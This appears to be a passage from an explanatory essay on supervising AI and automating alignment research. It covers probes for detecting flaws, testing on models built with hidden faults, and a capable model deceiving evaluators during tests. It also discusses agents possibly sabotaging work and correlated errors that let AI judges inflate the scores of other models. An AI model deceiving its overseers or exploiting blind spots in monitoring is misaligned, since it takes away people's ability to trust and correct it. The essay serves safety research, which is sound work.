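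Trusting a reading that no human can confirm therefore requires validating the probe on other cases. A probe that has only learned to detect whether a reviewer would object looks accurate on flaws that reviewers notice. Researchers could test the probe on flaws that specialists can confirm but ordinary reviewers can't, which it would miss if it only detects likely objections and catch if it detects real flaws. Passing this test would support trusting the probe up to the limit of what specialists know.

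Researchers can also build models with a known hidden fault and see whether the probe finds it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, recommends testing on such models. It also gives a reason to expect internal readings to keep working as models improve. A more capable model can deceive better during tests, but it isn't clear that it gets better at keeping the deception out of its internal representations. This is a good argument about deception but a weaker one about mistakes, because if the policy has no internal representation of the liver damage its drug causes, the probe can't detect one.

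Leike suggested combining internal readings with many other checks on whether a model's claims are consistent, such as asking the same question in different ways. He said a model that passed them all would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". But it could also be sincerely wrong, since a false belief can be as consistent as a true one.

A probe reading is most useful as a reason to look harder or to reject an output under the burden-of-proof rule. It warns the judge of a possible flaw without explaining it, and developers have to deal with false alarms. They also have to be careful about penalising the policy whenever the probe flags an output, because that favours flaws the probe misses.

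### Supervising only work that people can follow

In 2026, Leike proposed handing alignment research to an automated researcher about as good as its overseers. This plan avoids most of these difficulties because people could still follow the system's work. He argues that if people could eventually align superintelligence, such a system could too. He would start with research that has a measurable result, such as raising the PGR. For less measurable work, developers could have the system repeat its most interesting results many times.

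The drawback is that developers have to hold back from training or using more capable models until the researcher has done its work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports the plan but warns that a race could leave too little time for it. People would also have to keep working on the hard parts themselves, partly because they can't give useful feedback on research they don't do.

It may also be impossible to build an AI researcher that is only as good as its overseers. Leike noted in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that models' skills are distributed very differently from people's. A model that matches human researchers at every relevant task will probably be far better at many of them. Some of its work could then be beyond what humans can confirm before it was ready to take over.

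In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is cautiously hopeful, and most optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or with formal methods. Developers could automate that research first and use the results to help automate the remaining, "conceptual" research. This puts off the work that is hardest to check until people have better tools, but it depends on someone developing those tools.

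There has been progress on the easier part of the problem, failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents work on ten known alignment failures and compared them with 28 people experienced in AI safety research. According to the paper, its results cover only such measurable failures and may not carry over to open-ended research.

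### Errors that related models share

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* largely argues against relying on this kind of plan. The paper assumes that the AI agents are not trying to sabotage anything, but still predicts that training on human approval will leave in the mistakes that reviewers miss. Some of those may be mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. People can easily confirm this mistake once someone points it out, but they may not think to look for it.

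The agents may also make similar mistakes, because they share training data and often weights. Human research groups make different mistakes and correct each other. If ten copies of one model all misunderstand what an experiment measures, their agreement on the result is weak evidence, as is agreement among copies of a critic.

Different models make similar mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models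 become more capable.

Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions have one tempting wrong answer, which could fool people as well. But the effect on oversight is the same whatever the cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it inflated the scores of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

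A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* raised the problem of shared errors. Leike agreed that it was worth worrying about, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to correct such errors by changing the agents' instructions. He also thought that most of the small judgments in a research project don't matter much. His answer covers errors that people can recognise when they review the results, but not shared errors in arguments they can't evaluate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that some solutions for superintelligence will depend on such arguments.

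Later experiments would usually expose a mistake that everyone had missed, but a mistake about a new model's safety may not show up until the model is released. The plan also requires a series of safety assessments, because each generation of automated researchers has to assess the next. If each assessment has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%, and people may be able to follow only the first few.
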